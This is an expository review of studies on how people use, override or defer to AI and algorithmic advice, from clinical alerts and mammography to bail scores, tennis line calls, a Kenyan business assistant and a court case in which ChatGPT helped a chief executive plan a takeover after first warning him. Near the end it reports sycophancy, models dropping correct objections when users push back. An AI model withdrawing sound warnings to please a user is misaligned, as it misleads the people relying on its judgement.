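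Spending on antibiotics also suggests that some care changed. After adjustment, it was $0.15 lower per patient with AI, nearly four times the $0.04 that the model cost to run. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they compared several categories of medicine, so the saving could be due to chance. If it is real, it must come from different prescriptions, because better wording alone would not reduce spending on drugs.

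Failures were rare enough to explain why the main result was not significant, so the trial gives little reason to think the tool is useless. It does rule out a large benefit, since its estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A much larger trial could show whether the tool has a small benefit. To find out whether the notes improved more than the care, researchers would have to observe consultations or check which medicines patients received.

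### A safety net for radiologists

Errors were so common at Penda that most red alerts were correct. In breast cancer screening, doctors find cancer in only about six women per 1,000, so even a good AI will raise mostly false alarms. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, tested a warning designed for this situation. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

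Two radiologists read each woman's images. If either finds them suspicious, the radiologists discuss the case with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In PRAIM, radiologists could read the images in a viewer with AI. They first gave their own verdict. If a radiologist called the images normal but the AI rated them highly suspicious, an alert called the safety net marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

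This order protects the radiologist's first judgement from the AI's influence and keeps the number of alerts down. The AI rated 3,959 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious, but the software showed only 2,233 alerts, because it shows none when the radiologist already suspects cancer. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 9% of the alerts shown. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalled women in the AI group.

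Radiologists could accept an alert even when it was probably false, because accepting it only led to a discussion with colleagues, who recalled about half of the women they discussed. A Penda clinician who accepts a wrong alert may change a prescription on the spot, with nobody to catch the mistake.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Some of the women involved may have had a cancer that will only show up between screenings or at the next one, so Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow them for two to three years. The benefit of the accepted alerts is uncertain too. The second radiologist might have spotted some of the 204 cancers that Eisemann and colleagues state would otherwise have been missed. Of those 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous.

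After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), while recalling about the same share of women. The adjustment matters even more than in the Kenyan trial because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. Some used the AI viewer mainly for images that the AI had already tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest. The raw recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), but the adjusted rate was slightly lower (37.4 against 38.3).

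A randomised trial in Sweden supports the main finding. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. The AI also determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, so the trial does not isolate the effect of an alert.

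PRAIM also gives some evidence of how an AI's reassurance affects radiologists' effort. They spent a median of 16 seconds reading images that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds reading those with no tag. Part of the difference must come from the images themselves, since unremarkable ones take less time to read. Radiologists still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the AI group, so they were still looking for them. The study can't yet show how many cancers both they and the AI missed.

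### Feedback for peer reviewers

In late 2024, the machine learning conference ICLR tested AI feedback on peer reviews of papers submitted to its 2025 meeting. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* Their system checked finished reviews for vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, then drafted suggestions for the reviewer. Only suggestions that passed every automated test were sent, and reviewers were free to ignore them.

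More than 20,000 randomly selected reviews received feedback, and 27% of the reviewers who got it updated their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions in total. The updated reviews grew by 80 words on average, and researchers who didn't know which version was which usually preferred the new one. Authors and reviewers also had longer discussions when the reviewer had been selected to receive feedback.

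An uptake of 27% is low for a check that takes only a few minutes of editing, but the reviewers were unpaid volunteers who had already submitted their reviews. Feedback was assigned at random, so the longer discussions are good evidence that it had an effect. The preference for the updated reviews is weaker evidence, because it covers only reviewers who chose to revise. As with the notes in Kenya, the trial measured the quality of a document. Clearer reviews are useful to authors, but reviewing is also meant to select sound papers, and length and clarity don't show whether the conference did that better.

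### Comments on code

Programmers usually have a colleague review a change before adding it to a shared program, and many companies now add an AI reviewer. Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Code Review in Practice*, studied a company that made such a tool available to 238 people across ten projects. Developers resolved 73.8% of the AI's comments, a much higher uptake than in the peer review trial. But the average time to complete a change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, and most developers reported only a minor improvement in code quality.

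Some of the three quarters of comments that developers resolved may not have exposed a real flaw. A developer can resolve a comment because the suggested edit is quick and harmless, or just to clear it. The delay may have causes other than the AI, because the company did not assign the tool at random and the trend differed between projects.

Uptake also varies widely between tools. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) examined more than 22,000 comments by 16 AI review tools in 178 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Comments were more likely to lead to code changes when they were short, included a piece of code and concerned a specific part of the change under review. This fits the Kenyan clinicians' preference for short summaries.

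Developers also acted more often on comments from reviews they had started by hand. People who request a review are already prepared to change something. But reviewing only on request can still miss many flaws, because people who see no need for a review never receive the comments that might have surprised them. The finding is therefore compatible with Penda's experience, where waiting for clinicians to ask was the first version's main weakness.

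## Records of what happens when people override the machine

When a clinician at Penda rejected a red alert, only a panel of doctors could judge afterwards whether she was right. Courts and child-welfare agencies, by contrast, have records of what defendants and families did after a decision. Many have used risk scores for years while leaving the final decision to a judge or caseworker. Researchers can use these records to study whether people who override a score are using information it leaves out or making mistakes that following it would have avoided.

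Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, why overriding an algorithm can make a decision better or worse. An algorithm predicts from recorded facts, such as a defendant's age and past convictions. A judge has those facts too, but may also notice something nobody recorded, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and an override based on that may add knowledge. She may also respond to things that predict very little, such as the defendant's manner or her own tiredness, and an override prompted by those adds error.

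### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants before trial, and 13 of them miss a court date or get arrested again. An algorithm that also released 80 might choose 72 of the same people, 10 of whom did one or the other, and 8 whom the judge jailed. Nobody knows how those 8 would have behaved if released, so the algorithm's total could be anywhere from 10, which is better than the judge's 13, to 18, which is worse.

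Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They can't solve it by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, because the judge may have jailed them for a reason that isn't in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that such private information makes it harder to compare people with algorithms.

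An override may also serve a goal left out of the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge passing sentence may want to punish or deter as well as prevent new crimes, so rejecting a risk score need not be a mistake. Similarly, the café owner might choose a quieter street because it is close to her home.

Sometimes the override itself changes the outcome. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied parole officers in Georgia who could depart from an algorithm's advice on how closely to supervise someone. Stricter supervision than the algorithm advised led to less reoffending, while lighter supervision made no significant difference. But close supervision may prevent crime no matter who receives it, so the stricter overrides might have worked even if officers had picked people at random. The result is therefore weak evidence about the officers' judgement.

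### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a setting that avoids most of these problems. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm added up points for facts such as age and previous convictions to give each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended jail for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest score for a new arrest.

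Judges overrode 18% of an algorithm's recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended jailing and jailed 12% of those it recommended releasing. The advice still influenced their decisions, since release rates fell by about 14 percentage points at the score where it switched from release to jail.

The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence, so they had no other legitimate goal. They usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The researchers had copies of these reports, so they could see most of what the judges saw.

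To deal with the unseen outcomes, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that the court's rota matched judges with defendants more or less at random. Judges on similar shifts therefore saw similar defendants, but some released many more of them than others. The method has three steps:

1. Take all defendants below a given risk score. For each judge, work out the share she released and the share of those released who got into trouble.
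2. Fit a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how often defendants in the group would get into trouble if every one of them went free. The estimate needs little guesswork where some judges already release nearly everyone.
3. Repeat this for other risk scores, then compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants as she does.

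In the example, the extended line might show that about 11 of the algorithm's 80 defendants would get into trouble, compared with 13 of the judge's. Because both release 80 people, leniency can't explain the difference. A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did would get the same result, so any difference must come from disagreeing with it about who is risky.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the share of released defendants who got into trouble by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Without comparing judges with one another, the researchers could have said only that between 0% and 98% of them did worse than the algorithm.

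The share of judges who beat the algorithm could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth, and the comparison with random release is even less certain. But the main finding held when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, and when they weighted offences by their cost to society. A judge's results in the first half of her cases also helped predict her results in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

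### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for defendants with similar records. Experience, gender, race, political party and legal training did not reliably distinguish the two groups. Police work was the only background that did, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

The judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and not enough to the aggravating factors that court staff had noted, which were highly predictive. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors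 such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay.

These comparisons are only suggestive. Angelova and colleagues could not identify the best judges with confidence, so they put a judge in the better group unless there was at least a 90% chance that she did worse than the algorithm. That group probably includes some who did worse. Still, asking what information people used may help an organisation improve overrides more than counting how often they disagreed with the machine.

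Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report different results from another court, in the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's advice followed it 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it. The tool alone made more errors than the judges and was needlessly harsh, so they had more reason to override it than the judges in the bail study did. The bail study had no group of judges working without the algorithm, so it can't show whether the advice improved judges' decisions.

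### Hotline staff who caught faulty scores

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that rates the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, it marks the investigation as mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip it. The county later discovered that a software fault had fed the tool wrong values, often zeros, so some of the scores staff saw were too low or too high.

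It would have been unethical to deliberately show staff wrong scores as an experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores staff had seen and compared the corrected scores with what staff did. Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations in the cases that should have scored higher led to services for the family, compared with 15% in the others.

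The fault did not affect cases at random, however. In a later version of the research, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova caution that the underrated cases may have been riskier than others with the same correct score, so staff might have investigated them for reasons unrelated to the faulty number. But staff clearly weren't just following the score, and the evidence that they caught underrated cases remained after adjustment for allegation type and staff member.

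Staff were less successful when the tool wrongly marked an investigation as mandatory. They followed these flags less often than flags in general (57% compared with 66%). But they investigated wrongly flagged cases more often than cases without a flag, and fewer of those investigations seem to have led to services. This suggests some over-reliance, although there were only 41 such cases.

Hotline staff could check the score against the call they had heard and the original records, which still contained the correct values. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people who learned it with the tool would do as well. The tool didn't explain its scores. Explanations might have helped staff find the fault, but they might also have led them to skip the records.

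### Why both findings can hold

The hotline study compared how staff treated faulty and correct scores, while the bail study compared judges with an algorithm that was working as intended. People who are good at noticing when a tool is faulty can still make worse predictions than the tool does when it works.

The mistakes also differed in whether people could find them by reading the file. A hotline worker can see there that a family has had three earlier investigations, even if the tool has counted none. A judge can only estimate the risk that a defendant will miss court, and an algorithm that weighs the same facts consistently may do that better.

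Suppose staff review 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong because of a fault, and they correct 30 of those. In the other 950 cases, their overrides fix 20 wrong recommendations but replace 40 right ones with wrong ones. Overall, the overrides produce a net gain of 10 correct decisions. Once an engineer repairs the fault, the same habits produce a net loss of about 20. It may therefore make sense to encourage people to check the facts behind a model's advice but to be slower to replace its forecast with their own, provided the model has a good record on similar cases.

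### Why advice can be costly to reject

People may also follow advice because rejecting it is risky for them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tested this using a change in Kentucky's bail rules. Judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to demand money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The algorithm still calculated risk the same way, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant.

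Albright compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, who now got a lenient recommendation, with those just above it, before and after the change. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk rating, which some had apparently ignored, so she subtracted an estimate of the effect of that requirement. The recommendation alone made judges 30% to 40% more likely to be lenient in these borderline cases.

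Albright's explanation is that if a judge follows a recommendation to release someone who then commits a crime, the judge can share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation. She infers this from the pattern of decisions and does not measure blame directly. Sharing blame can't be the only reason people defer, because Anthropic's analysts followed their agent even though their client was fictional.

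A written warning from an AI could have the same effect in an advisory check. A manager who goes ahead despite the warning will have more to explain if the project fails, so she may drop a sound plan to protect herself.

### Overseers with biases of their own

People who argue for human oversight often assume that humans will correct a biased machine. Researchers at the European Commission tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of real people. Their pay depended on how many sums a person they hired had solved, or how much money a borrower had returned.

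Some participants decided alone, while others saw grades from a "generic" AI, which favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told those who saw AI grades which kind they had, but participants followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. Participants without AI tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the bias towards women but did not reduce the bias towards Germans, while the generic AI shifted choices away from women and Italians.

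Participants overrode the fair AI partly to choose the kind of applicant they had said beforehand that they preferred. But these preferences influenced choices just as much when people worked without AI, so having the final say let people keep their biases but did not strengthen them. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, although this may exaggerate its skill, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same pool of applicants.

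Human discretion can also reduce unequal treatment. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that the hotline tool alone would have sent investigators to 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of other cases. Staff using the tool investigated 62% and 53%. This smaller gap was about the same as before staff had the tool, so they kept the tool from widening it. Whether overrides make decisions fairer depends on the biases of both the people and the machine.

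### When the machine has the last word

A binding check removes the option to override, but it can change the decisions people make before the check. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied tennis, where from 2006 players could challenge an umpire's call and have it settled by the Hawk-Eye camera system. If Hawk-Eye's result differed from the call, the call was overturned in front of the crowd. Hawk-Eye recorded where every ball landed, whatever the umpire called and whether or not anyone objected, so no outcomes are missing from the data. It had also recorded some tournaments before challenges began.

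Umpires became more likely to call close balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed equally close inside it, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. This is probably because a wrong "out" is more awkward to reverse. It stops the rally, so the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Reversing a wrong "in" during a rally settles the point.

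The table shows errors per 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of the line, without adjustment for differences between tournaments.

| | Wrongly called in | Wrongly called out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umpires' calls before challenges existed | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Umpires' calls once players could challenge | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Errors left after challenges | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Almog and colleagues found no sign that umpires became careless overall because Hawk-Eye could correct them, but umpires' error rate on the closest serves rose by about 7 percentage points. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and the shift towards calling balls in was smaller and no longer statistically significant among those observed both with and without it. But umpires also changed their calls within matches, calling more close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned a wrong "out" and fewer after it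 overturned a wrong "in".

People who expect an AI to review their plans might similarly avoid whatever draws the most awkward objections, as Penda's clinicians may have done, even if doing so creates other flaws in the plans. A test that compares an AI's verdicts with old plans would miss such changes in how people plan.

Binding review suits tennis because where a ball landed is a fact, and Hawk-Eye measures it with an average error of only 3.6 mm. An AI's objection to a business plan is much less certain, and if it were binding, every false alarm would block a plan.

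### A score is not a critique

Most of the algorithms in these records are simple by today's standards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that courts still rely mainly on older statistical formulas, some of which only add up points. These formulas give the judge a number or a recommendation but no argument about the particular case. A language model's critique gives reasons, which may help people judge the critique when they can check those reasons. However, the screeners in the health competition were swayed most where checking was hardest.

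The timing also differs. Judges and hotline staff saw the score before they decided, whereas someone who submits a finished plan has already made up her mind. The tennis umpires did make their calls first, but they could not reject the correction.

To study AI critiques the way Angelova and colleagues studied bail scores, researchers would need thousands of similar plans, decision-makers assigned at random, and a clear measure of success. A large lender might have such records, but companies that make a few big, very different decisions each year do not.

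## Evidence from business, government and military planning

Companies, governments and armed forces make many of their most important plans only once, and it may take months to learn how a plan turned out. Trials of AI review are scarce for such plans, partly because too few of them are similar enough to compare.

Even when a plan's outcome is known, it is weak evidence of whether the plan was sound. Suppose that sound plans succeed 70% of the time and flawed ones 40%. Someone who thinks a plan is equally likely to be sound or flawed should raise the chance that it was sound only from 50% to 64% after seeing it succeed. A trial would therefore need hundreds of plans, and few organisations would choose at random which ones to review.

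### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Small firms are easier to study because there are so many of them. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés. In 2023, the researchers randomly selected 322 of them to receive an assistant based on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp as often as they liked. The other 318 received business training guides as a placebo, because earlier research had found that hardly anyone uses such guides.

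The assistant gave advice more than it checked plans. Owners asked it questions, and it usually answered with three to five suggestions. Some owners brought it a plan, including a restaurant owner who was thinking of changing the menu. The owners made every decision themselves. The researchers tracked their profits and revenue for the next two months, which few studies of AI advice have done.

Business results vary so much that 640 firms is a small sample. During those two months, monthly profits in the control group averaged about 25,700 Kenyan shillings, with a standard deviation of 27,900. A common rule of thumb for the number of firms needed in each group is:

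16 × (standard deviation / difference to detect)²

Detecting a 5% change in profit, or about 1,285 shillings, with a single comparison would take roughly 7,500 firms in each group. Otis and colleagues could use fewer because they surveyed owners three times before the experiment and four times after it started, and combined weekly and monthly figures into one index.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect, with an estimated gain of 0.05 standard deviations (95% interval −0.06 to 0.16). But the researchers had also planned in advance to compare businesses whose initial performance was above the median with those below it. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, while the stronger ones may have done over 15% better.

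The loss is better established than the gain, because the interval for the stronger businesses in the 2024 version just includes zero. The difference between the two groups remained significant after Otis and colleagues corrected for testing three such splits. The other two splits, by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, showed no clear difference.

### Why the same advice helped some owners and hurt others

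Stronger and weaker owners used the assistant in much the same way, sending similar numbers of messages on similar topics and receiving similar advice. A program trained to guess an owner's group from their questions was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Both groups also acted on the advice, since words from the AI's answers tended to reappear when owners later described what they had changed.

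Owners of weaker and stronger businesses followed different suggestions from the AI. When owners of weaker businesses described recent changes, about 53% of those with the AI mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of those without it. Owners of stronger businesses with the AI more often described changes specific to their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

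A discount can easily reduce profit. If a café earns 80 cents on a $2 coffee, a 10% discount cuts that to 60 cents, and the owner has to sell a third more cups to earn the same profit.

However, 55% of the stronger owners without the AI also mentioned discounts or advertising, so these changes can't be bad for every business. They may have suited the stronger businesses better, or the weaker owners may have lacked the money to carry them out well. Two months may also be too short for advertising to pay off. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, calls the entrepreneur's judgement the key factor. That is plausible, but the researchers did not plan the text analysis behind it in advance, and they could not randomly assign good judgement.

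If the researchers are right, owners can follow much of the AI's advice and still get very different results. One owner may pick the two good suggestions out of 15, while another picks the two that sound most familiar. The researchers had told owners that the AI might be wrong and to think carefully about which advice to follow, but this did not prevent the loss among weaker businesses. In many earlier experiments, AI helped weaker performers most, but those participants did narrow tasks for which the AI's help was mostly good or mostly bad. The owners had to choose from a mixture of good and bad advice, as does anyone who receives a long critique of a business plan.

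GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and current models are far more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to how much a newer model would help or hurt. A newer assistant would probably give owners fewer bad suggestions to choose from, but it would still depend on owners to describe their business accurately.

### Leaders who see good advice before bad

*An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026) comes closer to an advisory check because participants commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. The participants, who have at least a year's experience of leading or coordinating others' work, decide three business cases. The AI's messages are written in advance so that everyone who gets advice on a case reads the same text.

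In the first two cases, half of the leaders receive helpful AI advice after answering, and the other half work without AI. In one case, leaders estimate the value of a warehouse when the seller wants about $5.2 million but comparable sales suggest $4.44 million. In the other, they estimate the probability that a job candidate who passed a test is in the top 1%. Because 95% of the top 1% pass the test and 5% of the rest do too, the correct answer is about 16%.

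In the third case, everyone gets the same misleading advice. A company has spent $90 million on an AI model, but a competitor has launched a better and cheaper one. A full launch would cost another $10 million and would probably lose money. Finishing the model for internal use would cost $2 million and save $1 million to $2 million, so it would break even at best. Based on these figures, stopping is the best option, but the advice is to go ahead with a full launch to protect the money already spent. This is the sunk-cost fallacy, since the $90 million is gone whatever the company does. The advice also describes stopping as a sign of loss aversion, so a bad recommendation is presented as a correction of the reader's bias.

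The main measure is how far leaders move towards or away from the full launch after reading the message. The three options score 0, 1 and 2, so a leader who switches from the best-supported answer to the full launch moves by +2. Rønning will test whether leaders who first received good advice move further towards the bad advice. The experiment also records confidence before and after each case, which could show whether the advice reassured leaders who didn't change their answer.

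Rønning finished collecting data in September 2026, but the registration, last updated on 6 November, lists no results. The study included 102 eligible leaders instead of the planned 200. With about 50 in each group, the experiment can reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation, so finding no significant difference would not rule out a smaller one. The third case also has no group that reconsiders its answer without AI, so some of the change in answers could come from reconsidering alone. The cases have a best answer only because Rønning wrote them to have one.

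### A chief executive who stopped asking for criticism

In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), Vice Chancellor Will of Delaware's Court of Chancery describes how the head of a games company consulted ChatGPT about a contract he regretted.

Krafton, a South Korean company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million, plus up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. The contract let the studio's three leaders keep control of the studio and let Krafton fire them only for specified causes. In May 2025, Krafton's main forecast was that the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, would trigger about $192 million of the additional payment.

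Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, began to explore ways to avoid the payment, including firing the three leaders. On 2 June, his head of corporate development, Maria Park, warned him that Krafton would probably still owe the money even if it fired them for cause, and might face a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, and its answer was that the payment would be "difficult to cancel". He complained to Park about the contract but kept looking for a way to avoid paying.

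At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force to negotiate a deal over the payment or take over the studio. He also asked the chatbot what to do if there was no deal, and it wrote him a strategy. Will finds that Krafton followed most of the chatbot's recommendations over the next month. The table shows three of them.

| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Keep saying that quality and fans' trust come first | Posted a message to fans on the studio's websites, which falsely said that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game's development again |
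| Lock down publishing rights and access to the code | Took control of the studio's account on the game store Steam, so that the studio couldn't release the game |
| Prepare material for a legal defence | Sent the founders a letter of demands and collected evidence about one founder's film projects |

Krafton fired all three leaders on 1 July 2025, claiming they intended to release the game too early. In March 2026, the court ruled that Krafton had breached the contract and that the new justifications it offered during the lawsuit were pretexts. The court reinstated the studio's chief executive, Ted Gill, and extended the period for earning the payment by as long as he had been out of the job. It left damages for later, but the two sides settled on undisclosed terms, as 문 (2026) reports in *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*. Gill then left again, according to Holt (2026) in *Messy Subnautica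 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*.

After ChatGPT's warning, Kim asked how to proceed without a deal, and the chatbot could help him without saying that its earlier answer was wrong. Nothing in the opinion suggests that he argued it out of the warning, whereas in tests of sycophancy a model may withdraw a correct objection when the user disagrees. Anyone can get help with a plan the model has criticized by changing the request in this way, and may not notice having done so. For example, if a chatbot tells a café owner that her second branch will probably lose money, she can next ask it for a letter to persuade the bank to fund the branch.

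The case shows that this can happen, and sworn testimony and dated messages make it more reliable than most stories about AI at work. But Kim had deleted the chat that contained the warning, so the evidence for the warning is his own message to Park. The opinion also can't show how much ChatGPT mattered, because Kim had already ignored a similar warning from a colleague, and Krafton's lawyers and strategists might have planned a takeover without the chatbot.

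One lawsuit also cannot show how often executives ignore such warnings. If Kim had accepted ChatGPT's answer and let the studio release its game, there would probably have been no trial and no public record of the chat. Court cases are a poor sample of AI checks because they are likely to leave out cases in which executives heeded the warning.

### A prime minister's second opinions

Public statements by people who use AI usually contain even less detail. In an interview published on 3 August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used AI tools for a second opinion (Thanh Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). He asked them, for example, "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Slashdot's *Swedish PM Under Fire For Using AI In Role*, which quotes *The Guardian*, adds that he used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat.

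Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that AI can't give a meaningful opinion on political ideas and only reflects the views of the people who built it. She also warned that relying on it for simple things could lead to overconfidence, and said that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson's spokesman said that no security-sensitive information went into the tools.

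Dignum's first objection applies less to the questions Kristersson described than to asking a chatbot which policy is best. His staff can check what other countries have done, and a counterargument can be useful even if the model has no opinion of its own. But the model also selects which countries and arguments to mention. Kristersson did not name any decision that a second opinion had changed, so his statement is evidence that a head of government used AI this way, but not that it improved his policies.

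### Reviewing a military course of action

Armed forces already have a formal procedure in which staff officers review plans and advise the commander, who makes the decision. Under the US Army's manual *Planning and Orders Production*, the staff usually develops several possible plans, called courses of action, and checks that each one is feasible, suitable, complete, acceptable in its likely losses and risks, and distinct from the others. It then tests them in a war game. One officer describes a move, the intelligence officer responds as the enemy would, and the first officer answers that response. The staff notes where each plan runs into trouble, compares the options and recommends one.

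An AI could help with several of these steps, but its output is much easier to check for some than for others. Suppose a force needs 400,000 litres of fuel a day and its trucks can carry 320,000 litres per trip. A model that flags the shortfall is right unless the trucks can make a second trip that day. If the model predicts that the enemy will attack from the north, nobody can check the prediction until the operation begins, and perhaps not even then, because the enemy may react to what the force does.

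Simulations avoid part of this problem. In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory had language models write courses of action for a military version of the video game *StarCraft II*, then measured how the plans performed. People could comment on the drafts before the simulation ran. The AI planned and people criticised, which is the reverse of an advisory check, so the results can't show whether officers would improve their own plans after reading an AI's critique.

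*AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), by Probasco, Toner and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discusses the risks of giving commanders AI support. It recommends clear limits on what each system is for and training for the people who use it, partly because of automation bias. The guidance is sensible, but the paper is a policy analysis and did not measure whether AI changed or improved any plans.

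A direct test would have many military staffs plan the same operation, then give a random half an AI's critique of their first draft. The others would get the same extra time to review their drafts on their own. Officers who didn't know which plans had received a critique could then play each final plan several times against an opposing team, since a poor plan can win once by luck.
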